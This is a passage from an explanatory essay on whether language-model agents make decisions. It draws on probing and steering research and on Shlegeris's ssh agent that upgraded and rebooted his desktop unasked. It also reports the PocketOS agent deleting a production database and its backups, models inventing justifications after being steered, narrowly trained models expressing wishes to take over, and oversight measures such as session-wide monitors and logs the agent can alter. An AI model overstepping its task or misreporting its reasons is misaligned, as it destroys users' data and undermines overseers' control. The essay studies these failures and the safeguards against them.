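$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

where $h$ is the hidden state and the researchers fit $w$ and $b$. To find out whether an upgrade is readable at login, they would record $h$ at that moment in a few thousand sessions and note which of them led to an upgrade. They would adjust $w$ and $b$ until $p$ was high for those sessions and low for the others, and then try the probe on new ones.

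If the probe works, the model contains the information but may not be using it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical model that just outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, although counting in twos takes no planning. Similarly, a probe might predict an upgrade just by detecting that the login banner mentioned 227 updates.

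To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change it and see whether the output follows. One method, activation patching, copies part of the hidden state from one run into another. Another, steering, adds a direction $v$ to the hidden state:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push, and $v$ is often the difference between the average hidden states in two sets of cases, such as sessions with and without an upgrade.

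*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers turned down the internal units that stood for Texas and turned up the ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. If it had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin, replacing Texas shouldn't have had that effect.

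Interventions can mislead too, because a strong enough one can put a model into a state it never enters by itself. Careful researchers therefore also try random directions of the same length to see whether any disturbance would have the same effect.

### A maze with a useless key

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, by Arghal, Chen and colleagues, combines probes with tests of behaviour. The agent, GPT-OSS-20B, received a text map of the whole maze, with one token per square, and moved one square at a time towards a goal. The mazes were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to narrow corridors. The agent chose an optimal move 97% of the time in the smallest mazes and 79% of the time in the largest.

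The researchers then reflected the mazes, rotated them, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to how well the agent did, so it wasn't relying on a habit like "go right and down".

In another version, a locked door blocked the way and the agent had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in all 100 runs. Then the researchers removed the door but left the key, which now did nothing. The agent still reached the goal in 99% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them. Of the moves that weren't optimal, 75% went towards the key. In a third version, the maze had two equally short routes and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent picked up the key 67% of the time, and it reached the goal 71% of the time, compared with 76% in the same maze without a key.

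Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt didn't always suppress this association. That would explain how one agent can pursue a goal and also follow a cue. The goal and the cue can both add to a move's score, and the scores determine how probable each move is.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the goal adds 3.6 to the score of whichever move serves it, and that the association adds 2 to the score of a move towards a key. When a door requires the key, both add to the score of the same move, which leads the alternative by 5.6 and has a probability of 99.6% at a temperature of 1. Without the door, the direct move leads by only 1.6, and the agent goes for the key 17% of the time. If the agent has already achieved its goal but has to keep moving, the goal no longer adds to any move's score, so the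 association gives the move towards the key a lead of 2 and a probability of 88%.

Once it had logged in, the ssh agent was in a position like the last one. The pending updates played the role of the key, and because the request was already complete, little competed with them. On this account, the same explanation covers both the agent's competent search for the desktop and its unnecessary upgrade. The search is evidence that the agent could pursue a goal, but it doesn't follow that the upgrade served one.

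### What the probes found in the maze

Arghal and colleagues also trained probes to decode what was at each square of the maze from the model's hidden state. Before the model started reasoning about its move, a probe with one hidden layer identified about 70% of squares correctly. In mazes where that probe reached 76%, a linear probe reached only 39%. The decoded maps were coarse. They placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but they often missed walls.

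An agent may make a wrong move because its map of the maze is wrong. On average, 58% of the agent's wrong moves would have been correct if the maze had matched the decoded map. The researchers conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This evidence is suggestive, but some wrong moves will fit an inaccurate map by chance, especially on an open floor, where two of the four moves are often equally good. The real maze also predicted the agent's moves slightly better overall than the decoded map did (87% against 83%).

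Other probes tried to read the next ten moves all at once. The best of them got the next move right 66% of the time after the model had reasoned, up from 42% before. For a sequence of five moves, the hidden state before reasoning was more informative, and the probe got all five right 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would succeed 0.1% of the time, but mazes contain straight corridors, so a probe could beat that by predicting that the agent will keep going the same way. Still, the results suggest that reasoning turned a vague route into a definite next step.

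The interventions were less successful. The researchers patched in hidden states from mazes where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Changing a single layer at the tokens where the probes had read the map had no effect on the agent's moves. Patching worked only when they changed every layer at once, and only at the tokens that described the maze or at the one just before the move. Probes can therefore read the maps and plans, but nobody has yet shown that this agent uses them to choose its moves. The model may store the map redundantly, so changing one copy isn't enough, or the copy that the probes found may play no part in choosing a move.

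### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The best-known evidence that a model can use a plan comes from poetry. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected it to improvise most of the line and look for a rhyme at the end.

The researchers built a more readable approximation of the model out of 30 million features, units that often respond to one recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The planned word also affected earlier words in the line. The "rabbit" features helped to produce "like", which set up the comparison.

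The researchers then inserted the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems. The model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases, and it usually wrote a line that fit the word. After a first line about moonlight, inserting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the carrot poem, the same kind of intervention worked only at the line break.

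The 70% measures how reliably the model uses an inserted word, not how often it plans. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they say their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

Even so, this comes closer than the maze study to showing a model select an action for its outcome, because the model chose "like" partly to lead to a later word in its own text. Choosing an upgrade for its outcome would involve representing something outside that text, the later state of a computer, which the model may get wrong.

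### Do other models plan?

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same thing in Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, with up to 14 billion parameters. They say a model plans only if an internal representation causes a later word and shapes the words leading up to it. For example, a model that continues "Someone who handles financial records is" must write "an" before "accountant". The largest model chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time in such sentences, while the smallest always wrote "a". Turning up the features for the planned noun made "an" much more likely, even in mid-sized models that usually got it wrong.

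Rhyming couplets gave a weaker result. When the researchers pushed the larger models towards a different rhyme at the end of the first line, the second line ended with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words in between led up to it no better than the original words did. Some features prepared short phrases such as "in the night", but the models rarely planned a whole line.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compares probes and interventions more directly, in three families of open models. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break. The researchers then replaced the hidden state there with one from a poem that called for a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme in up to 63% of cases in Google's Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Those two models changed their rhyme only when the researchers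 altered the hidden state at the last word of the first line, which suggests that they use that word directly when they produce the rhyme. All three models would have seemed to plan at the line break if the researchers had used only probes.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, conclude the opposite, that implicit planning is universal and present in models with as few as one billion parameters. They tested 23 open models and could change the rhyme in nearly all of them by steering at a single token. But they used whichever token worked best, which was often the last word of the first line. Steering there would also change the rhyme in a model that had not planned "night" but looked back at "fright" when it needed a rhyme.

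Another test by Maar and colleagues provides better evidence. They took the second lines that the models had written, removed the last word, and asked each model to complete the line without seeing the first one. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance. The models couldn't look back at the first line, so the remaining words of the second line must have been leading towards the rhyme to some extent. Taken together, these results most likely mean that many models prepare for a word shortly before it comes, and only a few have been observed choosing it a line ahead.

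Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning might be rare because planning badly doesn't hurt a model in pretraining, where its guesses don't affect the text that follows. It does hurt the model in reinforcement learning, where it learns from its own output. If they are right, agents with a lot of reinforcement learning may plan more than these experiments suggest.

### Tool calls that researchers can read in advance

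Choosing a rhyme is very different from choosing a command, so some researchers have studied how models choose tools, the ready-made functions that agents call to search the web, send a message or check the weather.

In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took a model's hidden states just before it began its answer and averaged them over two or three example requests for each tool. They then subtracted the average for one tool from the average for a second tool to get a direction. Across eight models choosing from 15 tools, shifting the hidden states in this direction switched the call to the second tool in 56% to 78% of tests. The models almost never chose that tool otherwise, and shifts in random directions switched at most 3 calls in 210.

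In the three models that the researchers examined more closely, steering in the middle layers switched more calls than a push designed only to raise the score of the new tool's name. So part of the choice takes place before the model starts turning it into words. Some of the effect could still be trivial, since a push at the last layer may only raise that score.

Predicting the model's choice of tool from its hidden states was less impressive than changing that choice, because a separate program given only the user's request could identify the needed tool about as well. A request about rain in Tokyo, for example, is about the weather whatever is happening inside the model. To get around this, a further test used only tools from an airline's customer service. A probe still predicted the next call better than the controls did, and steering switched about half of the calls in the two models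 tested.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, asked whether reasoning models choose before or after they think. They studied two small open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which write a chain of thought and then either call a tool or don't. Before the first word of reasoning, a probe already distinguished the two outcomes with an AUROC above 0.9 on both benchmarks. (AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random case with a tool call above a random case without one, so guessing gets 0.5.) The probe became less accurate early in the reasoning and recovered by the end. Its prediction before the reasoning matched its final prediction more than 80% of the time, so the reasoning may have changed the choice in some cases.

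Steering also reversed between 11% and 79% of the choices at the strongest settings, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of steering. Steering with a vector taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. This shows something the probe can detect influences the choice. It doesn't quite show that the model had decided before reasoning, because the steering continued while the model reasoned. The probe would also detect an early tendency if the request itself made one action obvious.

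### Does reasoning ever settle the question?

*Why2Speak* (2026) describes a model that must choose whether to intervene or abstain, and that seems to decide before it answers. When the model answered directly, a probe could read its choice almost perfectly before it wrote anything (0.997), far better than a prediction from the text alone (0.621). When it reasoned first, the probe did about as well as the text prediction for most of the chain of thought, then improved near the end, reaching 0.976. Before reasoning, the model most clearly represented the type of intervention the situation might call for.

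The difficulty of the question probably matters too. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared probes with a second model that read the chain of thought. For easy questions that mostly test recall, the probe could give the final answer long before the text revealed it. Stopping the reasoning early on these questions saved up to 80% of the tokens with similar accuracy, so much of the reasoning wasn't needed for the answer. On hard science questions, it saved only 30%. The models also wrote things like "wait" or changed direction almost exclusively in responses where the probe's reading shifted sharply, which suggests these remarks weren't just for show.

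A probe can also detect an option the model is about to mention rather than its final answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) tested a smaller reasoning model on multiple-choice questions, just before it mentioned an option that it would later reject. The probe identified the upcoming option 79% of the time and the final answer only 30% of the time. One of the experiment's checks failed, and the paper doesn't claim that the result holds for reasoning models in general. But the result is a good reason to consider other explanations when a probe appears to find an early answer.

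On Mele's account, a decision settles an open question. If a probe could predict the upgrade from the model's internal state at login, the model might already have settled the question, or the question might never have been open, given this banner and these instructions. Changing the situation would help researchers tell which. If telling the agent that the owner would erase the disk that night reversed the probe's prediction, and restoring the earlier internal state brought back the upgrade, that would be good evidence that this state played a part in the choice. Nobody outside Anthropic can run this test on Claude, because it requires the model's weights, but they can run it on an open model in the same scaffold.

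### Do an agent's stated reasons report what moved it?

Just before the upgrade, the model wrote that a full upgrade would be best. This may not have been the agent's reason, because models often write explanations that leave out what influenced them. In 2023 experiments cited by Maar and colleagues, Turpin and colleagues biased models towards wrong answers. The models often gave those answers and wrote reasoning that justified them without mentioning the bias. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found the same problem in newer reasoning models.

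In steering experiments by Esakkiraja and colleagues, this happened when the researchers had changed the model's choice themselves, so they knew the cause. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. When the researchers steered it towards using a tool, it reasoned that the user might want the song, that the available function set the volume, and that the correct action was therefore to set the volume to 100.

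This was typical of the model. On one benchmark, the push made Qwen3-4B call a tool in 62 of 100 cases where it otherwise wouldn't have. Two other language models classified its reasoning and agreed on 58 of those cases. In 53 of those 58, the reasoning included invented facts or wishes that supported the call, and in the other five it mentioned an obstacle and dismissed it.

These experiments are unusual because the model has no text describing the push and has never needed to report one. They show that a plausible explanation can be wrong, but not how often ordinary explanations are wrong. Lindsey and colleagues found a mismatch without adding any outside influence. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by estimating the rough size of the sum while separately working out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding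 the tens. In their account, a model learns to explain addition by imitating the explanations people write, but learns to do addition in a different way.

If the same is true of administration, the agent's sentence about the upgrade may be an imitated explanation too. That sentence could still have made the command more likely, even if it left out the original cause.

Someone could test the sentence's effect without access to the model's weights. They could go back to that point in the log, replace the sentence with "these updates can wait until the owner is back", and let the model continue, many times. If the upgrades nearly disappeared, the original sentence had a real effect on them, whereas if they continued at about the same rate, something else in the text was causing them. We would learn more about the sentence's role from either result than from asking the agent to explain itself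 afterwards.

### The PocketOS confession

An accident in April 2026 shows how much weight people give to such explanations. Jer Crane's company PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, was using the programming tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane's post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds, with a single request to Railway, which hosted them. The OECD's AI incident database entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, mentions a 30-hour outage.

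After the agent wiped the database, someone asked it to explain itself, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. The title of Crane's post refers to this explanation. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* also places the explanation after the deletion, at Crane's request. People who confess usually remember what they did and why, so readers may naturally take the text as an admission from the only witness.

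But even an accurate list of broken rules doesn't explain why the rules failed to prevent the deletion. The agent might have misjudged what the request would delete, for example, or the rules might have had little influence at that point because the text in front of the model looked like a routine clean-up. A model can write such a list just by comparing the commands in the record with the rules it was given, and another model or a person could do the same from a copy of the record.

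The text also now contained a disaster and a demand for an explanation, so an apology admitting fault was a very likely continuation. Developers train assistants to accept correction, which made a confession more likely. The same model might well have confessed to a deletion that a different program had carried out, if the record attributed it to the agent.

A model may still sometimes be able to report on its earlier workings. When it writes an explanation, it processes the earlier text again, and later tokens can draw on the hidden states at earlier tokens. As long as the scaffold keeps the text unchanged, those hidden states are essentially the same as when the model issued the command, so information about what moved the agent may still be available. The explanation may not use that information, however. The addition example shows that a model can have one method in its hidden states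 and describe another.

An experimenter could test whether a model's confessions reflect its own workings by asking it to explain several records. Some would be genuine. In others, the experimenter would have inserted the destructive command at a point where the model was very unlikely to write it. If the model confessed equally readily to both and gave the same kinds of reasons, its confessions would be evidence about the record, not about its own workings. If it could tell them apart, it would have some access to whether an action had been its own.

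According to the OECD entry, the agent misinterpreted a routine task and made an "autonomous decision" to delete the database. The entry labels this text as AI-generated, and nothing in it suggests that anyone examined the model. Like the confession, the text is an interpretation written afterwards. Evidence about the cause would have to come from the exact text the model received before the deletion, the probabilities it assigned to other commands, and reruns that change one rule or message at a time.

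### What could "got impatient with apt" mean?

Shlegeris's phrase is fair enough as a description of behaviour. The agent checked on the upgrade far more often than was useful, even if the scaffold was largely the cause.

The model's own words in the log are poor evidence that it was impatient. Its promises to wait a bit longer are what a patient person would write. If those promises accurately describe what moved the model, it was patient and Shlegeris's description was wrong, and if they don't, they still can't support his description.

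"Impatient" could also refer to something in the hidden states, such as a representation that the job is overdue, which makes another check more likely. A language model has no clock, so it can only estimate elapsed time from timestamps and other clues in the text. Experimenters could therefore change the times in the log so that the upgrade seemed to have been running for ten seconds or for two hours, and leave everything else the same. A model that responded to the delay would act differently in the two cases, so one that checked just as often in both was probably repeating the checks already in the text.

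If the times did matter, researchers could look for the state in an open model. They would train a probe to detect from the hidden state whether the job was overdue, then push the hidden state in the opposite direction and see whether the agent checked less often or used a sleep command. If it did, "impatient" would be a reasonable name for a real cause of the behaviour. But neither the probe nor the intervention could show that waiting felt unpleasant to the agent, which is part of the word's ordinary meaning.

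## Is it the model, the character or the whole system that decides?

Shlegeris wrote that his agent decided to upgrade the desktop, but "agent" could refer to at least five things. It could be the trained network, whose fixed weights Anthropic was running for many customers at once, or a single run of that network on one evening's text. It could be the character who seems to be talking in the log, a helpful assistant who knows Linux. It could also be the network together with the scaffold that ran its commands, or perhaps those two plus Shlegeris, who had set the system up and told it what to do.

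The distinction matters for the first reboot because the character recommended waiting until the upgrade had finished, but the network and the scaffold together very probably restarted the machine during it.

The model's wording doesn't help much to show which of the three decides. In the log that bshlgrs published, the model writes "I" mostly when it apologises, and usually writes "we" or "let's" about the work, as people do in support forums.

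### Improvising an administrator

Before ChatGPT, people who worried about advanced AI mostly imagined agents that pursue a goal, genies that carry out orders, or oracles that answer questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' Simulators*. In *Simulators*, published in September 2022, the pseudonymous Janus argued that OpenAI's GPT was instead a simulator, which could produce the behaviour of things with goals and of things without them. A commenter on the forum post *LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients* quotes Janus's remark that GPT role-plays but doesn't seem to be a role-player, because "role-player" implies someone behind the mask.

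In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds describe chatbots as playing characters. A conversation usually begins with hidden text that describes a character, and the model produces what that character would probably say next. They hold that the underlying simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own. Shlegeris's instructions described someone who works in a shell, doesn't explain and doesn't wait for approval. If that person logs in to a desktop with 227 pending updates, an upgrade is a natural next step. On this view, the agent decided to upgrade only in the sense that a fictional character decides something, as Macbeth decides to kill Duncan.

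Unlike Macbeth, though, the character has no script. Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to a performer in improvised theatre, who starts with many possible characters and rules some out with every line. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only two characters fit the text just after the login. One does what the user asked and stops, and has a probability of 80%. The other is thorough, and has a probability of 20%. The first would continue by inspecting the system 10% of the time, and the second 80% of the time, so the model's next message inspects the system with a probability of 24%. If sampling happens to produce such a message, the probability of the thorough character becomes

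$$P(\text{thorough} \mid \text{inspects}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = 67\%$$

After a second inspection it is 94%, and the chance of a third is 76%. The system would usually have stopped, but now it usually carries on, because an unlikely first draw raised the chance of a second inspection to 57%, and that inspection then happened. Shanahan and colleagues don't claim that the network contains a list of characters like this, only that its output can look as if it did.

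Even if the agent is only playing a role, the upgrade replaced real packages on a real machine. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), which examines agents connected to tools and messaging channels, warns that small conceptual mistakes can grow into irreversible actions. Shanahan and colleagues accept this point, writing that it would be little consolation to someone who had sent real money to a real bank account to learn that the agent was only playing a role.

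But we can't tell from a real effect who decided on it. If an actor playing a king signs a cheque that turns out to be valid, the money leaves an account, and we ask the actor what he was thinking, because the king doesn't exist. If Janus is right, a language model has no actor to ask. Then the network and scaffold did upgrade the desktop, but they could have done so without anything in them choosing the upgrade for its result.

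The role-play view may also fit Shlegeris's agent less well, because Shanahan and colleagues were writing about models straight out of pretraining. They say further training may blur the distinction between the simulator and its characters, and the Claude model Shlegeris used had been through such training.

### A character that training selects

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who all work at Anthropic, apply the idea to fully trained assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. In their account, a network learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They think it is risky to attribute goals to the network but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, just as readers discuss what a character in a novel wants.

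The best evidence for the view that the character decides comes from training that changes behavior it didn't target. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, and it then expressed wishes to harm people or take over the world. In a related experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the 1880s. In both experiments, the only link between the trained behavior and the new behavior is that the same sort of person might produce both.

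The formula used for the two administrators also applies here if each training example counts as evidence about the character. Suppose the assistant has a 1% chance of being malicious before training on these examples, and that a malicious assistant writes insecure code unasked half the time, while an honest one does so 1% of the time. A single example raises the probability that the assistant is malicious to 34%. If the user has asked for insecure code, however, both assistants would write it, so the example is almost no evidence of which one is writing. Researchers have found that adding such a request to the training examples prevents the broad change in character. This is hard to explain if the model just learns to produce bad outputs, because the code is the same in both cases.

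Marks and colleagues also cite Wang and colleagues (2025), who studied versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly malicious after narrow training. Wang's team found an internal feature that strongly controlled this behaviour and also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. So the training seems to have strengthened a kind of character the network could already represent.

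If characters come from pretraining, changing how the pretraining text describes AI should change how assistants behave. Tice and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Marks and colleagues, found that adding more descriptions of AI systems behaving badly made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding more descriptions of good behaviour made it behave better. The training data for later models presumably includes text about Shlegeris's desktop, though nobody has measured its effect on them.

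None of these experiments involved administering a computer, but they make one explanation of the upgrade more plausible, which is that training selected a diligent, eager assistant and the standing instructions then gave it a reason to keep going. The account that Marks and colleagues give is rather flexible, though. When a model behaves as no person would, as when Claude Haiku 4.5 denied that 3 + 5 = 8 and corrected itself in the next sentence, they usually suggest that the behavior is a failed attempt by the network to portray the Assistant. They could say the same of the ssh agent starting a second upgrade on top of the first, but they could equally have explained a well-run upgrade as a successful portrayal.

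### Is a reliable character just a disposition?

If a network portrays a diligent assistant in nearly every conversation, it isn't clear what more it would need to be diligent itself. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activity in a network that control character traits. A person's diligence presumably depends on something in the brain with a similar role. A nurse who began by imitating a calm colleague may actually be calm after twenty years.

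A coin-flip experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that some of the Assistant's preferences belong to the network. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which the user promises to assign a harmless probability problem if a coin lands heads, and to ask for a plan to poison a city's water if it lands tails. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue in the user's voice. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, it generally favoured the outcome that led to the task Claude prefers, while the pretrained network it was built from was usually close to even. The Assistant's preferences therefore affected the text even when the model was writing as the user. Marks and colleagues offer several explanations, including that the network may have preferences of its own or that the Assistant's traits may affect everything the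 network writes.

On the other hand, the Assistant character can disappear in ways that a person's character doesn't. When Claude Opus 4.5 was given only a placeholder of the kind programmers put in templates, it answered with many lines of a Python program. The trained network therefore has dispositions, but they depend on text that keeps it in the role of the Assistant. Shlegeris's session supplied such text throughout, so for that evening it makes little practical difference whether we say that Claude was disposed to carry on or that it portrayed someone who was.

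### Tendencies that belong to no character

Reward training could also produce behaviour that fits none of the characters a network portrays. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can portray Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to portray an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob, who doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system as a whole misleads the user although neither character is lying, so an investigator who studied only the characters would miss the deception.

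Marks and colleagues use the term "router" for a mechanism that chooses among characters, and place it between two more extreme views. In one, the network is like an operating system, with no aims of its own, and all goal-directed behaviour comes from the characters that run on it. In the other, the network is an alien creature with its own goals that wears the Assistant as a mask. People who work on AI call this creature a shoggoth, after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. Marks and colleagues are unsure which view is right. They expect much more reward training to give networks more opportunity to develop aims outside any character. Such training grew substantially during 2025, though they say they didn't find that their account predicted behaviour any worse that year.

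GPT-5.1's habit of silently adding 1 and 1 is a small example of behavior that is hard to attribute to a character. The ssh agent's low chance of stopping might be another. Perhaps the Assistant is a thorough character, or perhaps training rewarded finished tasks and left the network with a tendency to produce one more command, whichever character it is portraying.

An experimenter could test how much the character matters by varying it while keeping the permissions fixed. The standing instructions could describe the agent as a contractor who charges by the task, an overworked night-shift operator or an enthusiastic new employee, and each version could run many times from the login. If the number of upgrades varied a lot between descriptions, the character would be strongly influencing the decision to upgrade. If it hardly varied, the tendency to upgrade would probably come from something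 more basic than the character. That second result would be ambiguous, though, because the model might ignore a one-line description and portray its usual Assistant throughout. Nobody seems to have run this test.

### Chalmers on conversations

In the abstract for his Simons Foundation seminar *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that we talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. The prefix lets him discuss their beliefs and desires without first settling whether they have genuine minds. He identifies them with virtual entities tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than with the abstract model or the hardware. The abstract for his *Selfridge Lecture* at Lehigh University calls them "at least" quasi-agents, which leaves open whether they are something more.

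This fits the way people talk about the accident. When Shlegeris wrote that the agent got impatient, he meant whatever had been working on his desktop for the last ten minutes, not every copy of Claude or a data-centre chip that was probably serving other customers too. On Chalmers's view, that entity began with the session and would have existed even if a different machine had computed every message.

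Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics of these conversations and leaves out phenomenology, or what the experience is like, if it is like anything. That omission is serious if we want to know whether the interlocutor is conscious, but it matters less to whether it decides, unless deciding requires consciousness. A more practical weakness of Chalmers's candidate is that the conversation's text does nothing unless a network continues it and a scaffold runs the commands.

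### What could carry a plan from one turn to the next?

Whatever decides on a plan has to keep it for a while, and most of the candidates can't easily do that. The weights can't have held a plan for this desktop, because they didn't change during the session and were the same for every other customer. They could hold only general tendencies, such as a readiness to install updates.

A plan can last through a single run, but only through the text that the network reads at each turn. Either the model has written the plan down, or the same text leads the model to the same plan every time. A private choice that left no trace in the text would be lost. The process is like a novel in which a different author writes each chapter after reading all the earlier ones. The hero can pursue a scheme for the whole book if each author can find it in the earlier chapters or guess it.

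Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A chatbot is asked to think of an object. It answers each question consistently with its earlier answers and, when the player gives up, names an object that fits. If the player regenerates the last answer, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits, so it can't have picked one at the start. They add that the problem is easy to fix by letting the model write the object down where the player can't see it.

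Researchers could treat the ssh session in the same way. They could start from the agent's first check of the disk space and generate the rest of the session several hundred times. If nearly every run ended in an upgrade, the text up to that point already determined the plan, even if the model hadn't written it down. If some runs upgraded the desktop, some tidied up Docker and some said goodbye, the agent had no plan to upgrade at that stage, however purposeful the published run looks. Later the text did contain a plan, since the model had written that a full upgrade would be best and might require a restart.

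The scaffold stored that text, which is a good reason to count the scaffold as part of whatever held the plan. The upgrade also continued in the background on the desktop between messages, when the network wasn't computing anything for the session. *Agents of Chaos* studies OpenClaw, an open-source framework that adds persistent memory and scheduling, so a plan can outlast a conversation and start the model again later.

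Shlegeris could have kept a plan better than the other candidates, because only his memory doesn't depend on the log, but he says he had forgotten that the agent was running. He also didn't know that an upgrade was under way, so it makes little sense to say that he and the agent decided on it together.

### Who settled what

Asking for a single decider may be a mistake, because several parties each settled part of what happened. Shlegeris appears twice in this table because he both wrote and used the scaffold. In most commercial products, the developer and the user are different people.

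| Question | Who settled it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent act without confirmation? | The scaffold's author | He told the model to continue without asking, and his program ran every command |
| Can it install software? | The scaffold's author | He told the model that it didn't need to ask |
| What ends the session? | The scaffold's author | His program paused only when a message contained no command |
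| What is the task? | The user | He made a one-line request and corrected it once |
| Is anyone watching? | The user | He walked away, and later let the agent continue |
| Should it stop after logging in? | The model | It wrote another command |
| What should it do on the desktop? | The model | It inspected the system, then started an upgrade |

The author's choices made the upgrade possible and even likely, but didn't determine it, since the same instructions would have allowed the agent to install a web server. The instructions also influenced the session in ways he can't have intended. They include a list of some machines the agent could reach, with a note that all of them have Docker. That may be why the agent looked for Docker on the desktop and ran Docker's test program.

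A scaffold, the program that surrounds a model, can leave the model much less to decide than Shlegeris's did. His offered only a shell, through which the model could do anything that his account could. Panchekha counts 22 tools in a coding agent called Amp, including separate ones for creating a file and undoing an edit.

Whoever wrote Ubuntu's login banner also contributed. The banner in the bshlgrs log announces the updates and gives the commands for checking for new ones and listing them. Ten commands after the login, the agent ran those two commands joined together. This step therefore needed less initiative than it first seems, though the model still had to choose to follow the suggestion, and the banner didn't suggest the upgrade itself.

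When someone other than the user writes an agent's instructions, the user may not know what those instructions settle. Milco, in *Proceed Without Asking*, complains that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, kept going in directions he hadn't approved. He then found that its hidden instructions described the user as away and unable to answer questions during a task. He got this text from the agent itself, so it may not be exact. If it is roughly right, the behaviour he saw as the model's wilfulness came partly from a choice Anthropic had made for him.

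The user's choice to let the agent carry on is the only one in the ssh session that nearly everyone would call a decision. His part is easy to overlook because he did so little. When the agent connected to the wrong server at the start, he pressed Ctrl-C several times and typed a correction, so he was ready to step in while he was watching. He could have stepped in again after he came back. It may already have been too late to save the desktop, but he saw what the agent was doing, knew he could stop it, and didn't because he was amused.

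## What does the answer change for the people who oversee agents?

Shlegeris could have protected his desktop without settling whether his agent decides anything. If the account on the desktop had lacked administrator rights, the agent could not have used apt to install anything, whatever caused it to try. Other kinds of oversight, such as predicting the agent's next failure, retraining it or reading its intentions from its messages, depend more on how it comes to act. Anyone doing these needs at least a rough answer to whether it decides.

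### Safeguards that help either way

Finding the desktop and logging in took no administrator rights, so an ordinary account would have been enough for the task.

The scaffold could also have required confirmation before steps that are hard to undo. Only a handful of the roughly seventy commands after the login made lasting changes: two upgrades, a new boot menu and two reboots. Since Shlegeris had walked away, the scaffold would have waited at the first upgrade until he came back. It is hard to know which commands should require confirmation. Most people would include rebooting, but regenerating a boot menu looks like routine upkeep.

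Backups limit the damage from an accident, though they don't prevent one. They have to be kept where the agent can't access them. PocketOS's agent deleted the live database and the backups with a single request.

A stopping condition works best as part of the program. Shlegeris expected the agent to stop after it found the computer, and his scaffold could have checked for a successful login and then ended the loop. Telling the model to stop is less reliable because the effect depends on how the model responds.

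Monitoring helps too, if it covers the whole session. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI recently added monitoring that evaluates an agent's full sequence of actions instead of each step separately. Stephen Casper of Harvard's Kennedy School thinks this should be standard. A command that prints the free disk space looks harmless by itself, but a monitor that compared the whole session with the one-line request could have detected that the task was over.

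Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, adds that the record of an agent's actions should be somewhere the agent can't write to. Shlegeris's agent ran its first commands on the same laptop as the scaffold, so it could probably have altered its own log.

The answer still partly determines how strong these safeguards need to be. Suppose the scaffold only refused commands containing "apt upgrade". An agent following a routine might give up or try a common variant, while one that wanted the packages installed might download them one by one. Removing the account's administrator rights stops both, so it is the better choice for someone who doesn't know which kind of agent they have.

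### When the remedy depends on the cause

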